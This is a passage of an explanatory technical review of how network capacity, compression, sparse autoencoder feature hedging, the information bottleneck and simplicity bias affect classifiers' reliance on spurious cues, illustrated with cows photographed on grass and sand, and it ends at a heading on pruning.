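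Sharing occurs in this model only if the features have a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, extreme values, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is simply present or absent exceeds this threshold if it is present in less than about 21% of inputs or more than about 79%. The cow and the grass, each present in half of the photographs, have a kurtosis of 1, so under this model each would be stored whole or dropped. But the model assumes that features are independent, so it leaves out the correlation of 0.8 that favors the merged code in the photographs.

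In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested how fully networks use this budget. They trained 3,200 autoencoders like those of Elhage and colleagues, each with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, and varied how rare the features were. In nearly every autoencoder, the features' capacities added up to almost exactly the number of dimensions.

They also proved that if the budget is fully used, the representation divides into subspaces at right angles to one another, with each feature entirely inside one of them. Features interfere only with others in the same subspace, where they spread out evenly in arrangements such as triangles and pentagons. If a trained classifier had this structure, a mixture of cow and grass could affect the other features in their subspace but none outside it.

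Ivanov and colleagues confirmed full use of the budget only in toy models, so it remains uncertain whether classifiers have this structure. They also distinguish features that share dimensions to save space, because they rarely occur together, from features that share dimensions because they are related in the data, such as the days of the week. They argue that the geometry of related features carries meaning and that methods for interpreting networks should preserve it. Cow and grass are also related in the data, but a classifier still needs to separate them when one appears without the other.

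### Feature hedging

The same kind of merging occurs in sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to study other networks. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called latents. Ideally, each latent represents one concept, or feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when there are fewer latents than features, a latent tends to include parts of correlated features that have no latent of their own, an effect they call hedging.

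Their smallest experiment has two features and one latent. The features point at right angles in a 50-dimensional space, so any mixing comes from the autoencoder. The first feature appeared in 25% of the inputs. When the second appeared independently in 20%, the latent learned only the first. The autoencoder adds a constant term to every reconstruction, and this term absorbed the second feature's average level.

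The researchers then linked the two features in different ways.

| How often the second feature appears | With the first | Without the first | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | The first feature only |
| Only with the first | 20% | 0% | The first plus some of the second |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | The same, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | The first minus some of the second |

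When the second feature appeared only with the first, its share in the latent was about a quarter of the first feature's. In the positively correlated case, the latent still mixed the two features, even though the percentages imply a correlation of only 0.13, far below the 0.8 between cow and grass.

A sparse autoencoder's loss usually has two parts, the reconstruction error and a penalty for activating latents. Chanin and colleagues attribute hedging to the reconstruction error. They calculated the loss for every blend of two features when the first appears alone in 30% of inputs and together with the second in 10%. The loss was lowest for a blend containing some of each feature, with or without the penalty. The eigenvalue method used for the cows also gives a blend. If the autoencoder has no constant term, the best direction contains about 0.3 parts of the second feature for each part of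 the first.

A strong penalty prevented mixing in the positively correlated case, because the mixed latent switches on for inputs that contain only the second feature, and the penalty discourages these extra activations. It didn't help when the second feature appeared only with the first, since mixing then causes no extra activations. It didn't help with negative correlation either.

Extra width removes this kind of merging, but it doesn't guarantee one clean latent per concept. With two latents, the autoencoder recovered the true features in both the positively and the negatively correlated cases. But when one feature appears only with the other, a wide autoencoder tends to develop a different fault, in which the latent for the general feature stops responding whenever the specific feature is present. For example, a latent for American cities might not respond to New York because New York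 has its own latent.

Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They trained an autoencoder on the activations of Gemma-2-2b, a language model with about two billion parameters, then added 64 new latents and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old one should lose that part. They measured how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions, compared this with the movement in a copy that had the same extra training but no new latents, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions.

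They repeated this for autoencoders with 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much greater in the narrow ones, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as width increased but never reached zero. They also added a single latent to an autoencoder with 8,192 latents, and it came to respond to links to style sheets in web-page code. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that appears mainly in such links.

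These measurements are of the autoencoder, and Gemma-2-2b itself may keep two concepts apart in its activations even when a narrow autoencoder combines them. An autoencoder used to examine a classifier could therefore merge cow and grass even if the classifier has not. The largest autoencoder had 65,536 latents, so the study does not show whether hedging disappears at much greater widths.

### Too few active directions

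An autoencoder can have enough latents for every feature and still have too little room if it can activate only a few of them at a time. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built data with five features, each present in 40% of inputs, so the average input contained two. They gave the autoencoder enough latents for all five features and varied how many it could activate on average.

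With an average of 2, it learned the five features correctly. With 1.8, it didn't, even though the researchers had started it from the correct answer. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each included a positive component of that feature. When the researchers made the correlations negative, the components became negative too. The four features were not correlated with one another, and their latents didn't mix with each other.

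The sign of the mixing thus matched the sign of the correlation, as it does when one number has to represent two properties. A latent for grass would include some "cow" if grass and cows usually appear together, and a negative amount of "sea" if grass and sea rarely do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter.

They also compared mixed directions with the correct ones, using data with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. An autoencoder limited to 5 active latents learned directions that mixed features, and its squared error was 2.73. With the 50 correct directions and the same limit, the error was 4.88. They prove that whenever the limit is below the true number of active features, the correct directions are not a local minimum of the loss. Some small change towards mixing always reduces the error,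 so better optimization can't prevent the mixing.

Raising the limit during training didn't fully fix the mixing either. When the researchers started at 2 active latents and raised the limit to 11, many latents remained mixed. When they started at 20 and lowered it to 11, the autoencoder recovered the true features. A limit that stayed too high also mixed some latents, but many others were correct, whereas a limit that was too low affected all of them.

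Simple classifiers that used a few autoencoder latents performed best when around 200 latents were active per input. This result came from autoencoders with 32,768 latents for two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Many published autoencoders use fewer than 100 active latents per input, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

Correlation may matter less in larger and more realistic data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of synthetic tests for sparse autoencoders, found that varying the strength of random correlations between features had a smaller effect than varying the amount of superposition. The results were still consistent with autoencoders mixing correlated features to improve reconstruction. Some features also appeared only when certain others did, and this extreme form of correlation probably masked some of the effect of the random correlations.

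### Small concept encoders

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier with two parts. The first, the concept encoder, turns the input into a number for each named concept, such as "has wings", and the second predicts the label from those numbers. People can inspect or correct these numbers, but this works only if each number describes its own concept and doesn't carry information about others.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) devised a score for this kind of impurity in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*. For each pair of concepts, they train a small network to predict one concept from the number that represents the other, then compare its success with how well the other concept's true value predicts it. If cow and grass are correlated, even a perfect cow value predicts grass fairly well, so only a difference from that level counts as impurity.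 The score runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means no impurity.

One experiment reduced the number of units in the hidden layers of the concept encoder while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and another shrank the part that predicts the label while leaving the encoder unchanged. Capacity here means the size of the hidden layers, and so roughly the parameter count, while the number of concept values stayed the same. Smaller networks had higher impurity and less accurate concepts, and shrinking the encoder had a considerably larger effect than shrinking the label predictor.

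The result fits the idea that a network with too few units mixes concepts, but it doesn't test the mechanism in the cow example, because the concepts in this experiment were independent. The smaller encoders were also less accurate, and the score rises when a number predicts its own concept badly, so part of the increase may reflect prediction errors rather than mixing.

Another of their experiments kept the network the same size and changed the data. They trained one model on images of simple shapes and another on copies whose background colour indicated the class 75% of the time. On clean test images, both models recognized the concepts about equally well, but the model trained on the coloured images was much worse at predicting the label, and its concept values were less pure. The researchers suspect that those values also encoded the background colour. A spurious cue can therefore enter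 a representation even when the network is no smaller and recognizes the concepts accurately.

The number of concept values, which sets the width of the bottleneck, may matter too, separately from the size of the hidden layers. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), Sawada and Nakamura propose that concept values take on unrelated information because the bottleneck is small compared with the space of image features. To fix this, they widen the bottleneck with extra values that don't have to match any named concept.

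### When the loss concerns only the label

The eigenvalue argument only partly applies to classifiers. The autoencoder merges cow and grass because its loss penalizes errors about both, whereas an ordinary classifier's loss penalizes only errors about the label. If the label is c and the code is one number, a cow-only code gives zero error. The best linear prediction from the sum has a squared error of 0.1 because it is 0 for all 100 conflicting images.

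The supervised loss is therefore lower for the code that had the higher reconstruction loss. Errors about the grass don't add to the supervised loss, so the share of grass in the best code falls to zero. A classifier whose representation is a single number can be invariant to the background if its earlier layers detect the cow without error and the cow determines the label. If they detect the cow with some error, the grass adds information about the label, and mixing it into the code can lower even the supervised loss.

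## Can limiting capacity ever remove the spurious cue?

Limiting capacity can remove the spurious cue if the limit is on how much information the representation can hold and the network detects the cow reliably. Encoding the grass then uses some of that capacity but adds little information about the label beyond what the cow provides, so a tight enough limit removes the grass. If the network detects the cow poorly, the same limit can remove the cow instead.

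### The information bottleneck

The case for compression rests on mutual information, written I(a;b), which is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces one's uncertainty about b. The perfect cow detector and the grass share 0.53 bits in this sense. Let x be the image, y its label and z the representation. The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999, is an objective that charges for every bit the representation keeps about the image:

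H(y|z) + β I(z;x)

H(y|z) is the uncertainty that remains about the label given z, and β is the penalty per bit. A representation is sufficient if it keeps everything the image reveals about the label. It is minimal if no other sufficient representation carries less information about the image.

These quantities are easy to compute for the 1,000 photographs if we assume again that the earlier layers detect cow and grass without error and that the photographs contain nothing else.

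| Representation | Bits about the image | Bits about the label | Bits about whether the image is conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values | 1.47 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Sum | 1.37 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Grass only | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Cow only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The cow-only representation is sufficient and minimal, and it gives the lowest value of the objective for any β between 0 and 1. Above 1, keeping a bit of information about the image raises the objective by more than that bit can lower it by helping to predict the label, so the best representation keeps nothing. The sum carries more information about the image than the cow alone and less about the label, so it always gives a higher value of this objective than the cow alone does, which is not true of the autoencoder's objective.

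Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, prove a general result of this kind. They call a variable n a nuisance if it affects the image but is independent of the label. For any sufficient representation,

I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y)

The right-hand side is the surplus, the information z contains about the image beyond what the label requires. If the surplus is zero, z contains no information about any nuisance. Achille and Soatto also show that when the image determines the label, there is always some nuisance about which z contains as much information as the whole surplus. A sufficient representation is therefore as insensitive to nuisances as possible exactly when it is minimal.

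In the cow example, whether a photograph is conflicting is a nuisance in this sense, because 10% of photographs are conflicting whether or not they contain a cow. The pair of values has a surplus of 1.47 − 1 = 0.47 bits, all of it about this nuisance. Compressing the pair to the cow value alone removes this surplus.

"Minimal" here refers to information, not width. In *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017), the same two researchers describe representations that have more dimensions than the data but carry less information. A narrow layer can also help, but their result requires the layer's output to remain sufficient. The sum of cow and grass isn't sufficient, because it has lost a tenth of a bit of information about the label.

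### Grass is not a nuisance

The bound covers only variables that are independent of the label, so it does not cover grass, which shares 0.53 bits with the label. Applying the bound to grass would wrongly imply that the cow-only representation shares no information with grass, because that representation has no surplus. It actually shares 0.53 bits with grass.

The proof makes clear where the argument breaks. It splits what z reveals about the label and the nuisance together into two parts:

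I(z;n) + I(z;y|n) ≤ I(z;x)

I(z;y|n) is the information z gives about the label y to someone who already knows n. If n is independent of the label, this is at least as large as I(z;y), and the bound follows. But grass is correlated with the label. Someone who has seen the grass is already 90% sure whether there is a cow, so seeing the cow adds only 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who hasn't seen the grass.

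Achille and Soatto considered a looser definition, under which a nuisance is anything that adds no information about the label once the image is known. If the image always determined whether a cow was present, grass would count as a nuisance, but so would the cow's shape and everything else in the picture. They rejected the definition for this reason.

Their result does apply to accidental correlations. Suppose camera tilt has nothing to do with cows, but by chance most of the tilted photographs in a small training set contain a cow. A network could learn to use the tilt, and a minimal representation would prevent this.

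Achille and Soatto tested compression on the CelebA faces. They trained one network to predict 40 attributes of each face and a second to rebuild the face from the first network's representation. As they tightened the limit on information, the rebuilt images kept the facial features, but the backgrounds and hairstyles became more random. The backgrounds are a fair example of a nuisance because they probably have little to do with the attributes. Hairstyle is a more doubtful example because some of the attributes describe hair.

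In this experiment, the researchers added noise to the network's parameters to limit how much information those parameters hold about the training set. They prove, under assumptions about the noise, that this also bounds the information in the representation. Limiting information is different from reducing the number of parameters. A standard network has enough parameters to memorize random labels for 50,000 small photographs, but a strong enough limit on information prevents this without removing any parameters.

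### When the network misreads the cow

The table above assumed a perfect reading of the cow. Suppose instead that the network reads the cow's shape correctly in 80% of photographs, while grass agrees with the label in 90%, and that for a given label the two err independently. Cows appear in half of the photographs, so Bayes' rule gives each piece of evidence a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right:

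grass: ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 2.20

shape: ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 1.39

Let g be +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and let s be +1 when the shape reading is "cow" and −1 when it isn't. The best possible score is 2.20g + 1.39s, and the best classifier answers "cow" when the score is positive. Because g has the larger weight, it always determines the sign of the score, as it did with the 88% reading in the first example. The classifier therefore misses all 50 cows on sand.

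Raising the accuracy of the shape reading to 95% increases its weight to 2.94, so the classifier follows shape whenever the two cues disagree. The expected number of errors in 1,000 photographs falls from 100 to 50, and the classifier finds 47 or 48 of the 50 cows on sand, but the probabilities it assigns still depend on the background.

| Background | Shape reading | Probability of a cow, shape 80% accurate | Probability of a cow, shape 95% accurate |
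|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | Cow | 97% | 99% |
| Grass | No cow | 69% | 32% |
| Sand | Cow | 31% | 68% |
| Sand | No cow | 3% | 1% |

With the better reading, moving a cow from grass to sand doesn't change the answer from "cow", but it lowers the confidence from 99% to 68%. Someone who acts only on answers with at least 90% confidence would still miss every cow on sand. In a country where cows and grass were unrelated, the right confidence would be 95% on both backgrounds.

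Better discrimination has reduced the errors without producing invariance, and further improvement would not produce it either, because the weight on grass stays at 2.20 as long as the shape reading has any errors. When that reading is 99% accurate, the confidence is 99.9% on grass and 92% on sand. Real errors also probably depend on the background, since long grass hides legs and bright sand may make an outline clearer, and this would change the weights.

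Minimality can't remove the grass here either. The four probabilities in each column are all different, so a representation that gave any two rows the same value would lose information about the label. A sufficient representation therefore has to record the background.

A tighter limit forces a choice between the two cues. Suppose the representation can take only two values, so it carries at most one bit. When the shape reading is 80% accurate, recording the grass preserves 0.53 bits about the label and recording the shape preserves only 0.28, so the best representation keeps the grass and discards the shape. When the shape reading is 95% accurate, recording it preserves 0.71 bits, so the best representation keeps the shape and discards the grass. The classifier's confidence is then the same on both backgrounds, but the representation preserves about 0.1 bits less about the label than if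 it kept both cues. So a limit on information can make a classifier invariant to the background even when the shape reading is imperfect, provided that reading is more reliable than the spurious cue.

### Two examples from Ahuja and colleagues

Ahuja and colleagues constructed one case in which compression alone is enough to find the right classifier and another in which it excludes the right features. The first case has the same structure as the photographs with a perfect cow reading. The core feature equals the label, and the cue agrees with the label more than half of the time, at a rate that varies between environments.

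Any score c + a·g with a between −1 and 1 classifies all four kinds of photograph correctly, so average training error gives no reason to prefer a = 0. Comparing environments doesn't help either, because all these classifiers are perfect in every one. But entropy, the number of bits needed to record something, is higher for cow and grass together than for the cow alone, and a classifier that uses only the grass makes errors. Choosing the lowest-entropy representation that allows zero error therefore selects the cow.

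The leftover weight on grass matters when a new place has backgrounds outside the range of the training data. Suppose a = 0.5 and a bare desert gives g = −3, compared with −1 for ordinary sand. A cow there scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the classifier misses it. If the new photographs contain only combinations that already appeared in training, the leftover weight does no harm.

Ordinary training would eventually remove this weight, but slowly. Ahuja and colleagues analysed gradient descent, which adjusts parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, on this example. They compared training with and without a penalty on the variance of the output, which they use as a stand-in for entropy. When the cue agrees with the label 90% of the time, the penalty reduces the cue's weight to a thousandth of the core feature's weight. In the same time, training without the penalty leaves the cue with at least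 9% of the core feature's weight.

Their other example uses exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The label is the XOR of two invariant features, flipped at random in a fraction q of cases. A spurious cue matches the label except in a smaller fraction of cases. If q is 20% and the cue is wrong 10% of the time, a classifier can reach 80% accuracy using the invariant features and 90% using the cue, as in the log-odds example. Recording the two invariant features takes two bits and recording the cue takes only one, so the bottleneck keeps the cue and discards the features that would work elsewhere.

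A representation that first computed the XOR would also need only one bit, which removes the difference in size. The cue would still be selected because it is more accurate. Compression does not account for the fact that this accuracy is temporary, so an additional requirement of invariance across environments is needed.

Real photographs resemble one example or another depending on how people labelled them. Ahuja and colleagues argue that in most data sets with human labels, the object determines the label. They allow an exception for blurred objects, where the labeller may also have relied on the background.

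Another experiment compared compression alone with ERM on four image data sets. The compression penalty did not change the number of parameters or the width of any layer.

| Data | Accuracy with ERM | Accuracy with compression |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, exact labels | 60.3% | 71.8% |
| Coloured digits, a quarter of labels flipped | 16.8% | 50.2% |
| Camera-trap photographs | 49.8% | 56.4% |
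| Objects from COCO, a photograph collection | 22.7% | 31.7% |

Compression raised accuracy on all four data sets. The camera-trap result is the least certain, because accuracy varied by 4.4 points between ERM runs. The digits with flipped labels come from Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, where the shape of the digit supports 75% accuracy. Compression raised accuracy on these digits from 16.8% to 50.2%, which is no better than chance with two possible labels. The penalty evidently weakened the reliance on colour that had caused the lower figure, but it did not get the network to classify the digits reliably. The theory predicts that compression alone should fail on this data set, because colour adds information that the shape lacks.

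### Cues that are simpler than cows

Features differ in how hard they are to compute as well as in how well they predict the label, and a limit on complexity tends to favour the easy ones. In the dialogue that closes Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, a character named Irma points out that a network with more parameters than training images can fit them perfectly in many ways, and that standard training tends to find the least complex. Spurious cues are often simpler to detect than the intended concept. Irma's example is a network that relies on large green textures to identify cows.

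"Capacity" in this passage means the complexity of the rule that training finds. The network has many parameters but still learns a simple rule.

Irma also gives a numerical example. The target, Y, is a million times a weighted sum of some features X₁. A second set of features, X₂, is caused by Y, and is a million times larger than Y in one environment and ten million times larger in the other. Predicting Y from X₁ takes coefficients of around 1,000,000, while predicting it from X₂ takes coefficients of around a millionth in the first environment and a ten-millionth in the second. A method that favors small coefficients will therefore tend to rely on X₂. No single rule based on X₂ fits both environments exactly, and a method based on invariance could use that mismatch as evidence.

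Too little capacity can also rule out every useful invariant model. Suppose Y = X², where X follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a spread that differs between environments. X is the only cause of Y, and there is no spurious cue. If the model can only predict multiples of X, the best multiple is zero in every environment, because positive and negative values of X are equally common and give the same Y. The resulting model is invariant but useless, since it always predicts zero. Allowing it to add a constant would improve its predictions, but the best constant is the average of X², which changes with the spread, so the model would no longer be invariant.

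Eric, the other character, concludes that invariance is more likely to succeed when the model has high capacity. For low-capacity models, he would reduce the weight on invariance and go back to ERM.

### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) introduces data sets for measuring how strongly networks prefer simple features. It defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. On a linear feature, a single cut-off separates positive from negative examples. On a "five-slab" feature, the two labels alternate across five bands, so a classifier needs four cut-offs.

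In one data set, each example had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, and any one of the 50 was enough to predict the label perfectly. The researchers trained several types of network, then shuffled either the linear feature or the five-slab features across examples and measured how well the networks still ranked positive examples above negative ones. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the ranking to chance. Shuffling all 49 five-slab features had no effect, so the networks had become invariant to 49 of the 50 predictive features.

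Limited capacity does not explain why the networks ignored the complex features. A network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the simple feature when there were 249 complex ones. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the simple feature learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy.

Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature less reliable, so that it could support at most 95% accuracy, and added seven-slab features that supported 100%. The networks scored about 95% on new data, and their accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the simple feature. This persisted after an extensive search over training settings. In the log-odds example, a more reliable core feature always determines the prediction when the two features disagree, because that calculation assumes the best possible use of the evidence, which gradient descent doesn't necessarily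 find.

The researchers found the same preference in images that placed a handwritten digit above a small photograph. Images in one class showed a zero and a car, and those in the other showed a one and a truck. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, relied entirely on the digit, even though GoogLeNet could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. Two common remedies also failed to remove the dependence on the simple feature in the researchers' data sets. One was averaging several independently trained networks, and the other was adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it.

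These data sets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues conjecture that the findings apply more widely to spurious cues. This would require the cue to be simpler than the core feature, which seems likely when the cue is a green texture and the core feature is a cow, but less obvious when the cue is a fence or a photographer's signature. "Simple" is also hard to define for photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work used partly artificial images because the field lacked a general definition of a feature, and they give a rigorous one for networks with a single hidden layer.

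### A proof for XOR

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) explains how training can lead a network to rely on the simple cue and keep relying on it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method of adjusting a network after each small batch of examples. Each input in their model is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, so neither number alone helps predict the label. The third number, the spurious cue, equals the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

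Four hidden units are enough to compute the XOR, and the theorem allows far more. It applies as d grows and conflicting examples become rarer, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d. After about as much training as a network needs to learn the XOR when there is no cue, the network has learned only the cue, so its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where cue and label agree and 0% where they conflict.

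The proof follows the network's weights through training. In a brief opening phase, the signs of the weights align with the cue, and the weight on the cue then grows exponentially. The weights on the XOR also grow, but from a much smaller start, because the signal appears only when a unit combines two numbers in the right way. Soon the network classifies nearly every example correctly and with high confidence. Each update is proportional to the remaining error, so the examples that follow the usual pattern now contribute very little to learning the XOR. The conflicting examples still produce large errors, but there are too few to change the outcome.

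The theorem does not cover a fixed share of conflicting examples, like the 10% in the cow photographs. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated this case with 100 numbers per input and ten hidden units. When the share was large enough, the weight on the cue rose and then declined, and several units learned the XOR after about 500 steps. Other units kept the cue, so the network had separate groups of units for the two features.

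They also worked out an idealized version with a single unit. If the unit learns only the cue, its confidence settles at ln((1 − λ)/λ), which for λ = 10% is 2.20, the same as the weight on grass in the log-odds example. From there, the XOR signal grows at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This is about 0.40 when 10% of examples conflict and 0.09 when 1% do. So when conflicting examples are ten times rarer, the idealized unit learns the core feature more than four times more slowly, though it does eventually learn it. The calculation leaves out the XOR signal's own effect on the errors, and there is still no full proof for a fixed share of conflicting examples.

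### Ignoring the cow and merging it with grass

A network that has learned only the cue and a network that has merged the cue with the core feature both fail on cows on sand. Shah and colleagues' shuffling distinguishes them in the cow example, again assuming perfect detection, because the two networks respond differently when either the backgrounds or the animals are shuffled among the 1,000 photographs while each photograph keeps its original label.

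| What the classifier uses | Original accuracy | Backgrounds shuffled | Animals shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass only | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Sum of cow and grass | 95% | 75% | 70% |
| Cow only | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Changing the animals doesn't affect the classifier that uses only grass. The classifier that uses the sum does worse when either the animals or the grass is shuffled, because it responds to both.

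The two failures also need different remedies. If a representation merged cow and grass because it had room for only one number, a second number would let it store them separately. Extra width did not help Shah and colleagues' networks, which already had room for the complex features and learned them as soon as the simple one was removed. Reducing their capacity would probably not help either, since the simple feature needs the least capacity.

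Shuffling measures only the network's output, so it can't show whether the network merged cow and grass in its representation or only in its final layer.

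## Do smaller or compressed networks rely more on spurious cues?

Smaller networks rely less on a spurious cue than larger ones in some experiments and more in others. The result depends on how reliable the core feature is, how common the conflicting images are and how heavily training weights them. When researchers compress a network or its input, the result depends mostly on what they remove. Nearly all of these experiments measure only the network's output, a limit they share with the shuffling test.

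### Small networks with reweighted training

The main evidence in favour of small networks comes from *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), a follow-up to the study that introduced Waterbirds. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained image classifiers of different sizes, dividing each image's loss by its group's share of the training set so that all four groups counted equally. In the cow photographs, this would make each of the 100 conflicting images count nine times as much as any other image.

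The CelebA experiments used a ten-layer network with widths from 1 to 96. Increasing the width adds parameters and also widens the representation. The Waterbirds experiments used a fixed network to extract features from each image, then trained only a final layer on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of those features.

| Data | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, large models |
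|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% (width 1) | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% (90 combinations) | 42.4% at best |

The large models here are those that classified every training image correctly. The small ones couldn't, and their worst-group training errors were 12.4% and 17.7%. Average test error fell as the models grew. The large models had their highest error rates on new images from the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, although they had made no errors on the training images from those groups.

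Reweighting was essential to the small models' advantage. With ordinary training, the worst group did badly at every size.

### Memorizing the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues attribute the result to memorization. A large network can reach zero training error by learning a rule that covers most images and then memorizing the exceptions, using details that don't recur in new images. They propose that training favours the rule that leaves the fewest exceptions to memorize.

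Of the 1,000 cow photographs, the grass rule gets 100 wrong, and the shape reading, which is right 88% of the time, gets 120 wrong. A large network has fewer exceptions to memorize if it uses grass, so it uses grass. Reweighting makes the exceptions add more to the loss while the network still gets them wrong, but it doesn't change how many there are, and once the network has memorized them they add almost nothing.

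A small network can't memorize 100 images, so it has to make some errors, and reweighting changes how much each error counts. When every group counts equally, relying on grass gives 50% error, because it fails on two whole groups, while relying on shape gives 12%, so the small network does better with shape. Without reweighting, the errors are 10% for grass and 12% for shape, so the network would use grass. This fits the finding that ordinary training gives poor results at every size.

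If each of the four groups has 250 photographs instead, the grass rule leaves 500 exceptions and the shape reading still leaves 120. Even a network that can memorize everything would then have fewer images to memorize if it used shape. Training doesn't directly minimize the number of memorized images, so this count is a simplification, but it predicts the reversal that Sagawa and colleagues observed.

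They tested the explanation on 3,000 artificial examples, each with 100 noisy numbers that depended on the label and 100 much cleaner ones that depended on the cue. When 90% of the examples followed the usual pattern, a small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the largest models levelled off at about 55%. Large models did better than every small one when the groups were equal in size, and they also did best when the researchers replaced the cue with noise. Small models had an advantage only if the cue was at least as informative as the core feature.

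The explanation also suggests discarding images from the common groups instead of reweighting them. If we kept only 50 photographs from each group, the grass rule would leave 100 exceptions and the shape reading would leave 24. On the real data, a large model trained on less than 5% of the images, selected this way, did about as well as a small model trained on all of them, both on average and on the worst group.

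So the limit on size helped by preventing memorization, while the reweighting led the models to use the core feature. A stronger penalty on large weights had a similar effect in the large models without removing any parameters. It lowered worst-group error but raised average error somewhat. Neither result shows that the small models were invariant to the cue, and they still misclassified about a quarter of the worst group.

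### Size under ordinary training

Reweighting requires someone to label the cue in every training image, and most data sets have no such labels. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, therefore studied ordinary training. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and the language model BERT, and trained each until it fitted nearly all of its training data. They also compared networks that started from random parameters with networks pretrained on a different and usually much larger data set.

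In none of these comparisons did a larger network do worse on the worst group.

| Starting point | Data | Effect of a larger network on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Waterbirds | Better |
| Pretrained | MultiNLI, pairs of sentences | Better |
| Pretrained | Two tasks on CelebA | Little change |
| Random parameters | All of these | Little change |

On Waterbirds, replacing a pretrained 18-layer network with a pretrained 152-layer one reduced worst-group error by about 18%.

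These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, because the two studies used different training objectives. Ordinary training doesn't push a small network to avoid the cue any more than it pushes a large one, so making the network larger removes no advantage.

Size alone doesn't explain the improvement on Waterbirds either, since networks that started from random parameters didn't improve as they grew. Larger pretrained networks probably improved because they start with a more accurate reading of the bird, though Pham and colleagues did not measure this directly. In the earlier calculation with cows, the classifier began to follow shape once the shape reading became more reliable than the grass. Pham and colleagues found that training with group labels generally gave better worst-group results than ordinary training, and they recommend larger pretrained models only when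 those labels are unavailable.

### Hard boundaries and noisy features

Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, found both patterns in one set of experiments. They generated points in a plane from two yes-or-no variables. One was the label to predict, and the other was a spurious cue that usually agreed with it. In a small share of the examples, they set the cue independently of the label. They trained simple networks of various depths and widths and measured how much accuracy fell on test data where the cue was independent of the label.

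In the easiest version, a straight line separated the two labels perfectly. Even ordinary training then produced networks that were robust to the cue until about 99% of the training data followed the usual pattern.

In a harder version, the core feature still determined the label, but the boundary between the two labels was complex. Larger networks were more robust here. For a network of fixed size, reliance on the cue grew as the boundary became more complex. The small networks apparently couldn't represent the right boundary and used the cue instead.

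In the last version, the points for the two labels overlapped, so no network could determine the label from the core feature alone. Larger networks now relied more on the cue, especially when few training examples had an independent cue. The 88% shape reading is such a case, because extra computation can't recover the shape of a cow hidden behind a fence.

For the two harder versions, the researchers put the examples with an independent cue in separate training batches. The results therefore come from a form of resampling, which is closer to Sagawa and colleagues' reweighting than to ordinary training.

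| Conditions | Training | Size that did better |
|---|---|---|
| Rare conflicting examples and a noisy core feature (Sagawa and colleagues) | Reweighted | Smaller |
| The same features in equal groups (Sagawa and colleagues) | Reweighted | Larger |
| Pretrained networks on Waterbirds and MultiNLI (Pham and colleagues) | Ordinary | Larger |
| An intricate boundary that a network can learn (Sreekumar and Boddeti) | Resampled | Larger |
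| A core feature that can't settle the label, with few independent examples (Sreekumar and Boddeti) | Resampled | Smaller |

A smaller network is thus more likely to help when the core feature is noisy and training gives extra weight to the few conflicting examples. A larger one is more likely to help when detecting the core feature takes more computation than a small network can perform, or when the groups are equal. The evidence for the last two rows of the table comes only from small networks and artificial points in two dimensions, so it is a weak guide to where the change would occur for photographs.

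Sreekumar and Boddeti also measured the statistical dependence between the features their networks learned for the label and for the cue. In the version with the intricate boundary, a loss of accuracy always came with strong dependence. But when the boundary was fairly simple, the features could be strongly dependent without any loss of accuracy. A network can therefore mix information about the two concepts in its features and still classify correctly.

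### Pruning a trained network

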